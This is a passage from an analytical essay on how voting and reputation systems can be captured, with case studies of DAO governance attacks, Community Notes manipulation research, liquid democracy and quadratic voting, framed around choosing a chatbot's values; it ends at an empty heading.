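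A token issuer can increase some holders' share of the vote by locking other holders' tokens. If a holder has 10 of 100 tokens and the issuer locks 80 of the others, that holder goes from a tenth of the votes to half without buying anything. In a January 2026 vote at World Liberty Financial, a crypto company linked to the family of US President Donald Trump, nine wallets reportedly held about 59 percent of the voting power, while buyers whose tokens the company still kept locked could not vote. If the owners of those wallets, who may have been fewer than nine people, all voted the same way, no one else's vote could have changed the result.

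### Steem and other people's tokens

Someone can also vote with tokens that belong to others. Steem is a social media blockchain whose token holders elect twenty "witnesses" to run it and approve changes to its software. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company that ran the main website and held roughly a fifth of all the tokens. Steemit had indicated that it would spend these tokens on development and not vote with them. The witnesses feared that Sun would vote with the tokens, so they changed the software to freeze them.

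On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, used STEEM that customers had deposited with them to vote for new witnesses. The new witnesses replaced all twenty leading ones and lifted the freeze. Replacing all twenty was possible because each account could vote for up to thirty witnesses and gave its full weight to every one of them. Under this rule, a bloc with 40 percent of the tokens beats a bloc with 35 percent in every contest and takes all twenty seats, although neither has a majority.

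The exchanges completely controlled these votes but had almost no economic interest in the tokens. If Sun's victory had made the token's price collapse, their customers would have taken the loss. Customers also faced a more immediate risk, because tokens used for voting were locked and released only in instalments over thirteen weeks. Binance's chief executive said he had thought he was approving a routine upgrade, and Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes.

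By then many users had had enough, and on 20 March they launched Hive, a copy of the Steem blockchain that kept people's balances but left out Steemit's stake. They could do this because the software and the records were public. People unhappy with a captured vote on a chatbot's values would rarely have such a good way out, because they can't copy a model that its developer keeps private.

A takeover like Steem's could still happen. Born and colleagues attribute 22 percent of Aave's tokens in late 2022 to exchanges, compared with 3 percent of Uniswap's. Some of these exchanges are decentralized, which means they run on smart contracts and have no manager who could decide to vote. The section "How can a process make sure that each person counts once?" covers the related method of buying or renting votes from willing holders.

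### Beanstalk and borrowed votes

Beanstalk was a project on Ethereum that issued a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a value of one dollar. It gave votes to people who deposited certain assets. Under its emergency procedure, supporters with two thirds of the votes could execute a proposal immediately once it was a day old.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted two proposals, one to hand over the project's assets and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The attacker had far fewer than two thirds of the votes and made no visible effort to get more. A day later the attacker took out a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. If it isn't repaid, the blockchain cancels the entire transaction, including the loan, so the lender risks nothing and will lend enormous sums to strangers.

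The attacker borrowed about $1 billion and converted it into assets that Beanstalk accepted as deposits. These deposits gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes, enough to execute the proposal, take the assets and repay the loan. The attacker did all of this in a single transaction. The Block puts Beanstalk's loss at about $182 million. The attacker kept less than half of that, because much of the loss came from the collapse in the value of Beanstalk's own token.

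Beanstalk's mistake was to count votes at the moment of execution. If it had used balances from an earlier block, the loan would have been useless, because a flash loan cannot last from one block to the next. The one-day wait gave little protection because the votes appeared only after it ended. Anyone who checked the proposal during that day would have seen hardly any support for it and no apparent chance of it passing.

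### Term Labs and an empty electorate

In August 2026 an attacker took control of several vaults at Term Labs, which develops Term Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, without a large loan or anyone else's tokens. The vaults pool customers' deposits, and outside managers called curators decide where to lend them. Depositors could vote to block a curator's changes during a seven-day delay, but they first had to convert ("wrap") their vault shares into a separate voting token, and almost none did. According to *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, a report from Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such attacks, five veto proposals between August 2025 and June 2026 drew no votes. In the largest vault, which held Ethereum's currency, ether, only one account could vote, and it held 0.05 wrapped shares.

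On 17 August the attacker deposited 0.5 ether in that vault, received 0.4852 shares and wrapped them. The voting supply was now 0.5352, and the attacker held 90.7 percent of it, enough under majority rule to decide any vote. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, worked out from the blockchain's records that the vault had about 2,838 shares in all, so the attacker's shares were 0.017 percent of what depositors owned.

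Rekt's *Term Labs*, an anonymous account of the attack, lists the formal requirements as 50 percent support, 5 percent participation and a voting period of just over six days, with no minimum holding to make a proposal. These were not obviously careless, but the contract measured participation against only the wrapped shares, and the attacker's half share was nearly all of those.

About four minutes after depositing, the attacker submitted a proposal with the same title and text as the curator's routine notices, including the instruction to "Vote YES to VETO the curator's proposed vault parameter changes." The proposal listed 17 actions below this text. The first three reduced the seven-day delay to zero, removed the expiry time for queued transactions and gave the attacker's program permission to act. The rest called in the vault's loans, added a new investment named "Fixed Recipient WETH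 Exit Strategy", whose recipient was the attacker, and put the whole balance into it.

The proposal was publicly visible for six days. Voting closed at 06:25:35 UTC on 23 August, and twelve seconds later the attacker executed the proposal and received 2,841.74 ether. Another wallet had put $5 into each of five smaller vaults that held USDC, a dollar stablecoin. It owned every vote in those vaults, and at 06:47 it used the same method to take 1.68 million USDC. Together, the ether and USDC were worth about $8.5 million.

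Accounts differ on what the votes cost, but the difference is negligible next to the $8.5 million stolen. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) repeats a press figure of $951. The deposits that Nexus Mutual describes would have been worth about $1,220 at the ether price on the day of the theft.

More importantly, they also differ on why the attack worked. Sawinyh, writing about four hours after the first theft, thought the attacker had never needed a majority, because Term's system treated silence as consent. Nexus Mutual and Rekt, writing later, say the attacker held a majority of the wrapped shares and used them to approve the proposals. Their explanation fits the voting rules better. If they are right, a depositor who trusted the notice and voted yes would have voted for the theft.

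In its first statement, quoted by The Block, Term Labs confirmed "a governance exploit impacting Term vaults" but gave no cause. According to OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026), the company later said that the attacker had used proposals to cut the delays to zero and had then installed a fake controller, a manipulated price source and a worthless loan token. It also said that it had found no damage to its main lending contracts. Term Labs did not explain in either statement why a proposal could switch off the delay that was supposed to contain it. Rekt notes that this could have been deliberate or a mistake.

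Depositors could have won this vote. The largest depositor in the ether vault wrapped 2,837 shares at 07:59, more than an hour after the money had gone. If this depositor had done so before 17 August, the attacker would have lost by almost 6,000 to one. Others who wrapped their shares that morning saved two further vaults.

### Do buyers bear the losses?

The best defence of token voting is the shareholder's argument from the previous section, that large owners lose the most from a bad decision. It probably holds for routine matters, such as the interest rates a lending DAO charges.

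The argument holds only if the voter owns the tokens, keeps them long enough to be affected by the result, and has no larger conflicting interest. The exchanges that voted on Steem did not own the tokens they voted with, and the Beanstalk attacker did not hold tokens long enough. The Term attacker owned the shares and lost most of their value when the vault's share price fell by 97 percent, but that loss was at most about a thousand dollars, and the gain was several thousand times as large.

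A takeover by buyers can also be fair to the other owners. DigixDAO had a treasury worth more than all of its tokens. According to the security firm Sigma Prime, traders noticed this and pushed to dissolve DigixDAO so that holders could exchange their tokens for a share of the ether in the treasury. The price of the token rose towards the value of that share. Sigma Prime calls DigixDAO a "questionable victim", and the only apparent losers were people who wanted the project to continue.

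In a token vote about how a chatbot discusses elections, there might be no treasury to take, and a buyer would want the outcome itself. A campaign could buy enough tokens to win the vote and sell them afterwards, paying only the trading fees and any fall in the price. The price may not fall if the decision harms voters who use the chatbot but doesn't reduce the project's income. A bad decision causes buyers a loss only if it also lowers the token's price, and bad decisions about values often won't.

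### What the safeguards can and cannot stop

A balance snapshot taken at a block before a flash loan makes the loan useless for voting. It doesn't stop someone from voting with tokens they bought or borrowed for a week, or an exchange from voting with deposits it already holds for customers. A snapshot taken when the proposal is made also limits defenders, because holders who learn of an attack and rush to buy or register tokens are too late to use them in that vote.

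Delays give people time to object or withdraw their money. With no delay at Token of Power in June 2026, an attacker proposed, approved and executed the theft of about $1.58 million within one block, according to a TRM Labs analysis reported by Bitcoinist. A delay doesn't help if nobody reads the queue or if the proposal can remove the delay. Sawinyh suggests that any change to the delay should also be delayed. He also recommends a higher proposal threshold and a deposit that the proposer forfeits after a veto. These measures would have made the Term attack more expensive, but they would not stop an attacker who can afford them.

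Some DAOs therefore give a guardian or a small council the power to cancel a proposal that has passed. In the vault system that IPOR documents, a guardian can do this instantly if a change looks malicious or results from a stolen key. A guardian would very likely have stopped the Term attack, but only if they read every proposal. A dishonest guardian can also block honest proposals, including one to dismiss the guardian.

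A veto also gives its holder a great deal of power without any tokens. Suppose three voters have one vote each, two votes pass a proposal, and a guardian G, who does not vote, can cancel the result. The winning coalitions are G with any two of the voters and G with all three. On the Banzhaf index from the first section, G is decisive in all four of these coalitions and each voter in two, for a total of ten swings. G therefore has 40 percent of the voting power and each voter 20 percent. The index slightly overstates G's power, because G can block proposals but cannot pass one alone.

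Letting the three voters overrule G when they are unanimous would restore the balance. G and each voter would then be decisive in three coalitions, so all four would have 25 percent. But this override would have defeated the purpose at Term Labs, because the attacker owned every vote in the five USDC vaults and could have met the unanimity requirement alone.

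## How does reputation turn into power over a group's decisions?

At Term Labs, anyone with about a thousand dollars could buy control of a vote. A group can make this harder by weighting votes by reputation, which members have to earn from one another. In *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation*, Znidar and Kolonin (2026) recommend this as an alternative to token voting, which they think gives authority to investors who may take little part in a network and too small a say to its developers, users and maintainers. But if reputation also adds weight to the votes that confer it, the members with the most reputation have the largest say in who earns more.

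### The feedback loop

Suppose that a member's score in the next round is the sum of the ratings he or she receives, each multiplied by the rater's current score:

Rᵢ(t + 1) = c₁ᵢ·R₁(t) + c₂ᵢ·R₂(t) + … + cₙᵢ·Rₙ(t)

Here Rⱼ(t) is member j's score in round t, and cⱼᵢ is the share of j's praise that goes to member i. If each member's shares add up to 1, the total number of points stays constant, and under mild conditions the scores settle after enough rounds. Sergey Brin and Larry Page used this kind of scoring in 1998 for PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive and gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. In 2003 three Stanford researchers applied it in EigenTrust, a method for file-sharing networks, where users had to guess whose files were safe. Both methods also distribute a small part of the total separately. PageRank spreads it over all pages, while EigenTrust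 reserves it for users trusted in advance, who may well be the founders.

A forum might have three early members with a weight of 5 each and ten newcomers with a weight of 1 each. If the two groups disagree, the early members win 15 to 10. Suppose praise, counted by the giver's weight, then sets the weights for the next round. The early members give 90 percent of their praise to one another and the rest to newcomers. The newcomers, who mostly read the well-known authors, give half of theirs to the early members and half to one another. The early members hold 18.5 of the 25 points after one round, 19.9 after two, and eventually about 20.8. Each of them then has nearly seventeen times the weight of a newcomer, up from five times.

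Under this rule the head start makes no difference in the long run, because the final scores depend only on who praises whom. If all thirteen people began with equal weights, the same pattern of praise would lead to the same split. The loop can even favour newcomers, if they do better work and the early members praise it. Where points add up and never expire, as on most forums, an early start does matter, because older members have had more years to collect them.

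### Karma and privileges

On LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, each upvote adds its strength to the author's reputation score, called karma, and users with more karma cast stronger votes. According to the site's published code, a normal vote counts 1, or 2 from users with at least 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a "strong" vote, which counts 1 from a new account, 6 at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and at most 16. The EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, runs on the same software and also ties vote strength to karma.

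A member with 25,000 karma has a strong vote worth 10 points, enough to cancel the strong votes of ten new accounts. The scale slows the loop down, because ten times as much karma raises a strong vote only from 6 points to 9. LessWrong also lets readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, and those votes don't change the author's karma. A good argument for an unpopular view can therefore earn karma, as long as readers judge its quality separately from whether they agree with it.

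Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers, uses thresholds instead. Users have long needed 15 reputation points to vote an answer up and 125 to vote one down, and after that every user's vote counts the same. But at 3,000 points, users on the larger sites can also vote to close a question to new answers. Long-standing members thus have more control over what the site discusses than over how it scores the answers. Stack Exchange also caps the points a user can earn from ordinary votes at 200 a day, so one very popular answer can't make its author powerful in a day.

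### Early advantage

Early votes can influence later ones even when every vote counts the same. In a randomized experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor took about 100,000 new comments on a social news site, gave some a fake upvote and others a fake downvote, and left the rest alone. The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32 percent more likely to upvote it, and the comment's final score was on average 25 percent higher. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect because other users corrected them.

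Random assignment rules out the explanation that the favoured comments were better. There was clear herding on politics and on culture and society, but none on economics. This suggests that votes on values may be prone to herding, though the experiment covered comments on only one site. LessWrong's design may add to the effect, because a new post starts with its author's own strong vote. A post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9, while a newcomer's starts at 1.

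Reputation can also get people appointed to positions of authority. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels claimed that democratic organizations come under the control of a few leaders as they grow, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested this claim in 2014 on 683 wikis, websites that their readers can edit. Wiki administrators have no extra votes, but they can delete pages and block users. As the wikis gained contributors, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing administrators undid more edits by experienced contributors. These findings are correlations, and the drop in appointments may be harmless, since a mature wiki may need few new administrators. The rise in undone edits is harder to explain as harmless, because these contributors knew the rules and were probably not vandals.

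### Delegation as borrowed reputation

Members can also delegate their votes directly to someone they trust. Germany's Pirate Party tried this on a large scale with LiquidFeedback, a program in which members proposed policies and voted on them. Members could delegate their vote on all issues, on one subject area or on a single issue, and could take it back at any time. The recipient could pass the delegated vote on along with their own. Votes were public, under pseudonyms.

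*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013, with almost 500,000 votes on 6,517 proposals. Most voters held no delegations, and only 38 ever held more than 100. Delegations became more unequal over time. Early on, members of small groups often delegated to one another, but later most delegations went to a few "super-voters" who did not delegate back. Members don't seem to have chosen these super-voters mainly for their opinions. Before one member delegated to another, the two had voted the same way 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a random pair.

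Kling and colleagues recounted every vote without the delegations, and 84.9 percent of the results stayed the same. Delegates often had the power to change the result but did so in only about a third of those cases. The more delegations they held, the more often they voted with the majority. Kling and colleagues suggest that members chose their delegates carefully, and that delegates knew everyone could see their votes and withdraw support at once.

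This is good evidence that a few delegates were not regularly overruling the party, but weaker evidence that their influence was small. The recount leaves out the people who delegated, without showing how they would have voted themselves, and it misses any influence that prominent members had while others were still making up their minds. The delegates' potential power was also greater than the Banzhaf index suggested, because the index assumes that each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. The Pirates approved roughly seven proposals in ten, and a proposal usually needed two thirds of the vote to pass. Many votes therefore ended close to the threshold, where a few dozen delegated votes could decide them.

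Super-voters keep their power even when they don't use it, and Kling and colleagues warn that there is no reason to assume their restraint will last. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) argues that there is still a case for spreading power more evenly when super-voters act responsibly. It proposes letting voters name several acceptable delegates, so that a program can choose among them to limit how many votes any one delegate holds. Many Pirate Party members stopped using LiquidFeedback after a dispute over whether super-voters were democratic.

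### How Community Notes counts agreement

In the systems above, a large and loyal faction can give its favourites as many points as it likes. Community Notes, which X started in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, is designed to prevent this. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful, which researchers call bridging.

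X has no list of who belongs to which camp, so its model infers the camps from the ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core of the model as

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

The model predicts a rating r from the average rating μ, the rater's generosity iᵤ, the note's quality iₙ, and the match between the rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's slant fₙ. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty on large values so that a few ratings can't produce extreme ones. If a note's supporters all come from one side, the viewpoint match accounts for their support and the quality score stays low. X displays a note only if its quality score is above 0.40.

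Once the raters' positions are known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line through its ratings. Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +0.4 and 10 have a viewpoint of −0.4, and that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.4 for everybody. All 90 members of the large camp rate the first note helpful and all 10 members of the small camp rate it unhelpful. After subtracting 0.4, the line runs from −0.4 on one side to 0.6 on the other, and its height in the middle, which is the quality score, is 0.1. The second note gets 81 helpful ratings from the large camp and 9 from the small one, so the line is flat at 0.5. Both notes have the support of 90 people in 100, but only the second passes. (The penalty, which this example leaves out, would lower both scores somewhat.)

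In this example, the quality score falls by 0.05 if one member of the small camp changes a rating from 1 to 0, but by less than 0.006 if a member of the large camp does the same. Bridging therefore gives each member of the small camp nine times the weight of a member of the large camp, because their viewpoint is scarce rather than because of money or past praise. It also makes an account that can pass for a member of the small camp unusually valuable.

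Most notes on X are neither accepted nor rejected. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, which run to January 2025, X rated 7.9 percent of 1.85 million notes helpful and 4.0 percent unhelpful, and left the other 88.1 percent waiting for more ratings. That is tolerable for notes, but a developer who used this rule to choose between two ways of discussing abortion would often get no decision, and the model would keep doing whatever the developer had chosen beforehand.

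### Earning standing by matching the consensus

X also scores the raters. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, part of the program's own guide, sets out a first round of scoring followed by a second that leaves out raters with a poor record. A rater's score is

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of valid ratings, s is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of times the rater marked as helpful a note that others overwhelmingly identified as abusive. Raters need at least 0.66 to stay in. Someone who matched the result in 21 of 30 cases has a score of 0.70 and passes, but one helpful rating for an abusive note would lower it to 0.37. Only ratings that come before a note has a settled status are valid, so nobody can raise a score by copying known results.

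This rule can't stop raters from guessing the result. In September 2022 Twitter (now X) gave them more reason to guess by requiring new contributors to raise a "Rating Impact" score from zero to five before they could write notes. They gain points when their ratings agree with a note's eventual status and lose points when they don't. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes.

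Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. It could also be seen as success, because X wants people to look past their own camp when they judge a note. Other changes could also explain the shift, since Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and the program was growing. Longer-standing raters shifted more than new ones, which suggests that newcomers alone did not cause the change but doesn't separate the new rule's effect from everything else that happened that autumn. The rule also penalizes dissent less than it might appear to, because notes that never get a settled status don't affect a rater's score, and the camps disagree most on those notes.

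The worry is more serious for questions of value. If most raters are wrong about a vaccine's side effects, later evidence may show it. There is no such check on their views about how a chatbot should talk about euthanasia, and the score would favour typical views, as Shapley and Grofman's majority standard does.

### How well it resists organised raters

Some people organise against notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a note correcting a claim that an account called Shadow of Ezra had made about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note gained helpful status within about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status and disappeared from public view. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. They could not show that the appeal caused the note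 to lose its status, and notes sometimes lose it when publicity brings in ordinary raters.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested this danger by running X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked good notes as unhelpful. When these saboteurs made up less than about 10 percent of raters, the filter on rater scores removed most of them. At about 12 percent, none of the good notes appeared, because the saboteurs had shifted the consensus enough that their ratings matched it and they passed the filter. The exact threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions, but any system that judges raters by a consensus they help to create has such a threshold.

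X has more than a million contributors, so controlling 12 percent of them would be very difficult. Selvam and colleagues studied a much smaller attack, in which a few accounts pretend to belong to opposing camps and then agree on one note. Adding simulated votes to real ones, they found that fewer than ten extra ratings could lift up to 10.7 percent of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. If the accounts could pass only for moderate members of each camp, the figure was 7.0 percent. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as unhelpful could be rescued this way. They estimate the cost for one note at about $30, almost all of it for phone numbers to register the accounts. (The section "How can a process make sure that each person counts once?" deals with fake accounts.)

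Those figures describe the core model alone, but X adds other checks. It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The last check hardly hinders accounts that pose as both sides, so X added another. It compares a note's score with the score from ratings that X requested from a random sample of contributors, and withholds the note if the two differ too much. Attackers can't choose who is in the sample. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X asks 1 percent of contributors, an attack needs a hundred times as many accounts. The estimate is sensible, but it comes from a cost model rather than real attacks, and four of the seven authors work on Community Notes.

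Heavy users pose a problem even when they are honest. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) describes reruns of the production algorithm that excluded more and more of the most active raters. The set of published notes changed noticeably, so a small group with a lot of spare time has a large influence on what everyone else sees.

Researchers disagree about what should earn a rater more weight. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the existing model, after adjusting for viewpoint, treats all raters as equally informative about a note's quality. They propose multiplying the note's quality by a number ρ for each rater, which is high if that person's ratings follow the quality scores after adjusting for generosity and viewpoint. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election,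 their version needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings for the same accuracy on widely rated notes, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less. Nobody knows a note's true quality, so accuracy here means closeness to the estimate that many more ratings would produce.

Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from their own habits and viewpoint, so consistent dissenters keep their influence. But someone who votes a party line without reading the notes is also very predictable, and Goyal and colleagues raise this objection to any method that equates consistency with quality. Their own method has the opposite weakness, because it rewards raters for following scores that all the raters produce together, and a large enough group could in principle shift those scores as Truong's saboteurs did.

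### Liquid Rank

*A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2022) proposes governing whole communities by reputation, with each member, human or AI, holding power according to its ratings. The researchers work at SingularityNET, which runs a blockchain-based network for AI services. They worry that a hostile AI system, or a few people who control one, could take over a community that makes decisions by computing power or money. Their method for calculating reputation, Liquid Rank, extends PageRank by adding other sorts of ratings and letting old ones fade. Everyone can inspect the ratings, and those from humans take "unconditional precedence" over those from machines.

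Znidar and Kolonin update it so that a community can include reputations from elsewhere. In simplified form, the new ratings give member i a provisional score of

dᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ·Gᵢⱼ·Rⱼ / Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ·Rⱼ

where Fᵢⱼ is j's rating of i, Rⱼ is j's own reputation, and Gᵢⱼ is the financial value behind the rating, if there is any. The member's reputation then moves part of the way towards this score:

Rᵢ(t) = (1 − C)·dᵢ + C·Rᵢ(t − 1)

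With C = 0.8, a single round makes up a fifth of the result, so a burst of praise has little lasting effect. A community can then blend in outside reputations at fixed proportions. In one example, a member's outside score counts for 20 percent of their overall reputation. When an identity check raises the outside score from 0.5 to 1, the overall reputation immediately rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

The term G weights each rating by its financial value, so money can still affect reputation. Suppose one customer with a reputation of 0.9 rates a seller at 1 after spending $100, while nine customers with reputations of 0.5 rate the seller at 0 after spending $10 each. The provisional score is 90 / 135, or about 0.67, and the seller's reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.53. If all ten ratings had the same financial value, the provisional score would be 0.17 and the reputation would fall to 0.43. Communities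 can leave G out, but Liquid Rank does not by itself separate reputation from wealth. The 2026 formula also has no term that puts human ratings first, so a designer would have to add that rule.

Kolonin and colleagues tested several versions in a simulated marketplace where 5 percent of sellers charged for fake services, 5 percent of buyers praised those services, and both groups occasionally changed identities. The table shows the share of honest buyers' spending that went to the dishonest sellers over half a year, with 1,000 participants.

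| Reputation system | New identities every 182 days | New identities every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Similar to PageRank | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Ratings weighted by transaction value | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Also weighted by the rater's time in the market | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Also weighted by the rater's total spending | 2.2% | 0.3% |

The plain version did slightly worse than no reputation system. Weighting raters by their time in the market cut losses most in both cases, without needing to favour those who spend more. These results concern fraud, where a service is either real or fake. The paper concludes that the method can improve democratic governance, but a marketplace simulation gives little support for that. Znidar and Kolonin are more cautious about the extended version, and say it still needs simulations of its stability and resistance to manipulation before anyone uses it.

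### Where the defence of reputation holds

The usual defence of giving reputation weight is that it keeps out spam and rewards people who do the work. A site open to everybody can't give every new account an equal say in its rankings, because an advertiser could quickly open a thousand accounts. Members who have spent years answering questions have also shown some judgement and commitment, more than buying tokens shows.

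This defence is convincing for decisions that someone can later check without asking the raters again. Buyers find out whether a seller delivered, and programmers whether an answer works. A group can then base a rater's weight on results, as the logarithmic weights for competence require, and correct it when the rater turns out to be wrong. The defence also holds fairly well for decisions about shared work that mainly affect the people doing it, such as which style guide a wiki's editors should follow. Mistakes in these decisions do little harm, and unhappy contributors can often start their own copy.

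It fails for most decisions about AI values, because no later result can correct a rater's weight and the people most affected may never have posted anything. Reputation can still help in a limited way, such as by deciding whose reports of duplicate or fraudulent submissions get attention first, provided that everyone's vote on the merits counts equally. A threshold like Stack Exchange's 15 points suits this use better than a sliding scale, because a new participant can reach it within days and nobody gains by going far beyond it. The group would also need an appeals process, since a filter that removes advertisements can just as easily remove an unwelcome proposal.

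## Do quadratic voting and similar formulas hold back large holders?

A group can keep counting tokens, rather than replace them with reputation, but give each additional one less weight. Quadratic voting is the best-known way to do this. Casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. A participant with a hundred times as many credits as another can cast only ten times as many votes on it. How far this restrains wealthy participants depends on where the credits come from and on whether one person can vote from several accounts.

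### Why the price rises with the square

Suppose people pay for votes with money. A voter who already has v votes pays about 2v dollars for one more. Let u be what it is worth to her, in dollars, for her side to win, and let p be the amount by which one more vote raises her side's chance of winning. She should keep buying until the next vote costs as much as she expects to gain from it:

2v = p·u, so v = p·u / 2

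If p is the same for everybody, people buy votes in proportion to u, so the side that values winning more in total gets more votes. Only a quadratic price has this property.

In the group of five from the first section, suppose each of the four would pay $300 for a chatbot that lays out both sides of the abortion question, and the fifth would pay $1,000 for one that gives an opinion. With p = 0.02, the four buy 3 votes each, for $9 apiece, and the fifth buys 10 votes for $100. The four win by 12 to 10, in line with the $1,200 and $1,000 that the two sides would pay in total. Now suppose the fifth person becomes twice as rich and so would pay $2,000. They buy 20 votes for $400 and win, though they care no more about abortion than before. If people's willingness to pay rises in proportion to their wealth, their number of votes does too, so the rule is plutocratic even though the cost rises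 with the square of the number of votes.

The assumption about p is also doubtful. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, who gave quadratic voting its modern form, show in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) that p differs between voters once everyone acts on what they expect the others to do. Someone with extreme views on the losing side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to win alone. But Lalley and Weyl prove that in their model the expected loss from such cases approaches zero as the number of voters grows. The model assumes that voters act independently and that each has a single account.

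### Three rules under one name

In the version above, people buy votes with money. A second version is the only one of the three that gives everyone the same budget, in credits they can spend only on the issues on the ballot. With 100 credits, a participant can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 votes on each of four. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) analyses this version.

Quadratic voting can protect a minority from a majority that hardly cares. In Masley's example of a town voting on a mosque, suppose 80 Catholics and 10 Muslims have 100 credits each. If every Catholic spends 1 credit against the mosque and every Muslim spends all 100 for it, the mosque wins by 100 votes to 80, but the Muslims have no credits left for other issues. If every Catholic spends 4 credits instead, they cast 160 votes and the mosque loses.

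Equal credits also give power to whoever writes the ballot, because adding a second proposal that threatens the Muslims would force them to divide their credits. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Voting* lists agenda control among the method's limitations. And because leftover credits are worthless, people spend them even if they care little about anything on the list, so votes show only which of the listed issues matter most to each person. ("What happened when people voted on AI behaviour with equal and unequal power?" describes an experiment that used quadratic voting on AI questions.)

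DAOs often use the name "quadratic voting" for a third rule, under which a wallet's voting weight is the square root of the tokens it holds. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes, and someone with 100 tokens has 10. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026), in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, call this square-root voting to distinguish it from the other two. Voters don't spend their tokens, so they can use their full weight on every proposal, and their votes don't show how much they care. Kiayias and Lazos (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain governance, grant that such methods reduce the effect of wealth but note that voting weight still depends on it, whether people own the wealth or only manage it, as the exchanges did at Steem.

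### Splitting a holding

Square-root voting dampens wealth only if each holder uses one wallet, and opening another on a public blockchain costs almost nothing. If someone divides w tokens equally among n wallets, each wallet has √(w/n) votes, and the total is

n·√(w/n) = √(n·w)

Under quadratic voting, a holder with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes by keeping them in one wallet, or 1,000 votes by splitting them evenly across a hundred wallets. People who work on these systems have long known this, but some have hoped that transaction fees, minimum balances or a different formula for converting tokens into votes would make splitting pointless. In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) tested mathematically whether these measures would work. They work at Circle Research, part of the company that issues the USDC stablecoin.

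Their first result covers every rule that sets votes by wallet balance. Suppose a wallet with m tokens gets f(m) votes, and f(m) is more than zero for at least one m. Someone with a tokens can fill a/m such wallets, rounded down, and therefore has at least

⌊a/m⌋ · f(m)

votes. This total grows in step with a, whatever the shape of f. A fee of c tokens per wallet means only that each wallet uses up m + c tokens instead of m. Voting power that grows at least in proportion to wealth is what these formulas were supposed to prevent.

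For the square-root rule, one can work out the best split exactly. Let A be the attacker's budget in tokens, after any one-off cost of setting up the attack, and let x be the balance in each wallet. Each wallet uses x + c tokens, so the attacker can afford A/(x + c) of them, and together they cast

V = A·√x / (x + c)

votes. The value of x that makes V largest is x = c, where each wallet holds exactly as much as it cost to open and use. Putting this back into the formula gives

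V = A / (2√c)

With 10,000 tokens and a fee of c = 0.01 tokens per wallet, the attacker can spend half the budget on fees to open 500,000 wallets and put 0.01 tokens in each. Together the wallets cast 50,000 votes, 500 times as many as a single wallet holding all 10,000 tokens. Doubling the budget to 20,000 tokens doubles the votes to 100,000, whereas an honest holder who doubles the tokens in a single wallet gets only 41 percent more votes.

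Higher fees reduce the slope but don't change this pattern. The fee would have to exceed a third of a holder's tokens to stop them from gaining by opening a second wallet. For someone with 10,000 tokens, that is more than 3,333, and nobody with fewer tokens than the fee could afford to vote. A minimum balance would also exclude small holders. If every voting wallet needed at least 100 tokens, the holder of 10,000 could still get close to 1,000 votes, while anyone with 99 tokens would have none.

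### Replaying fifty votes

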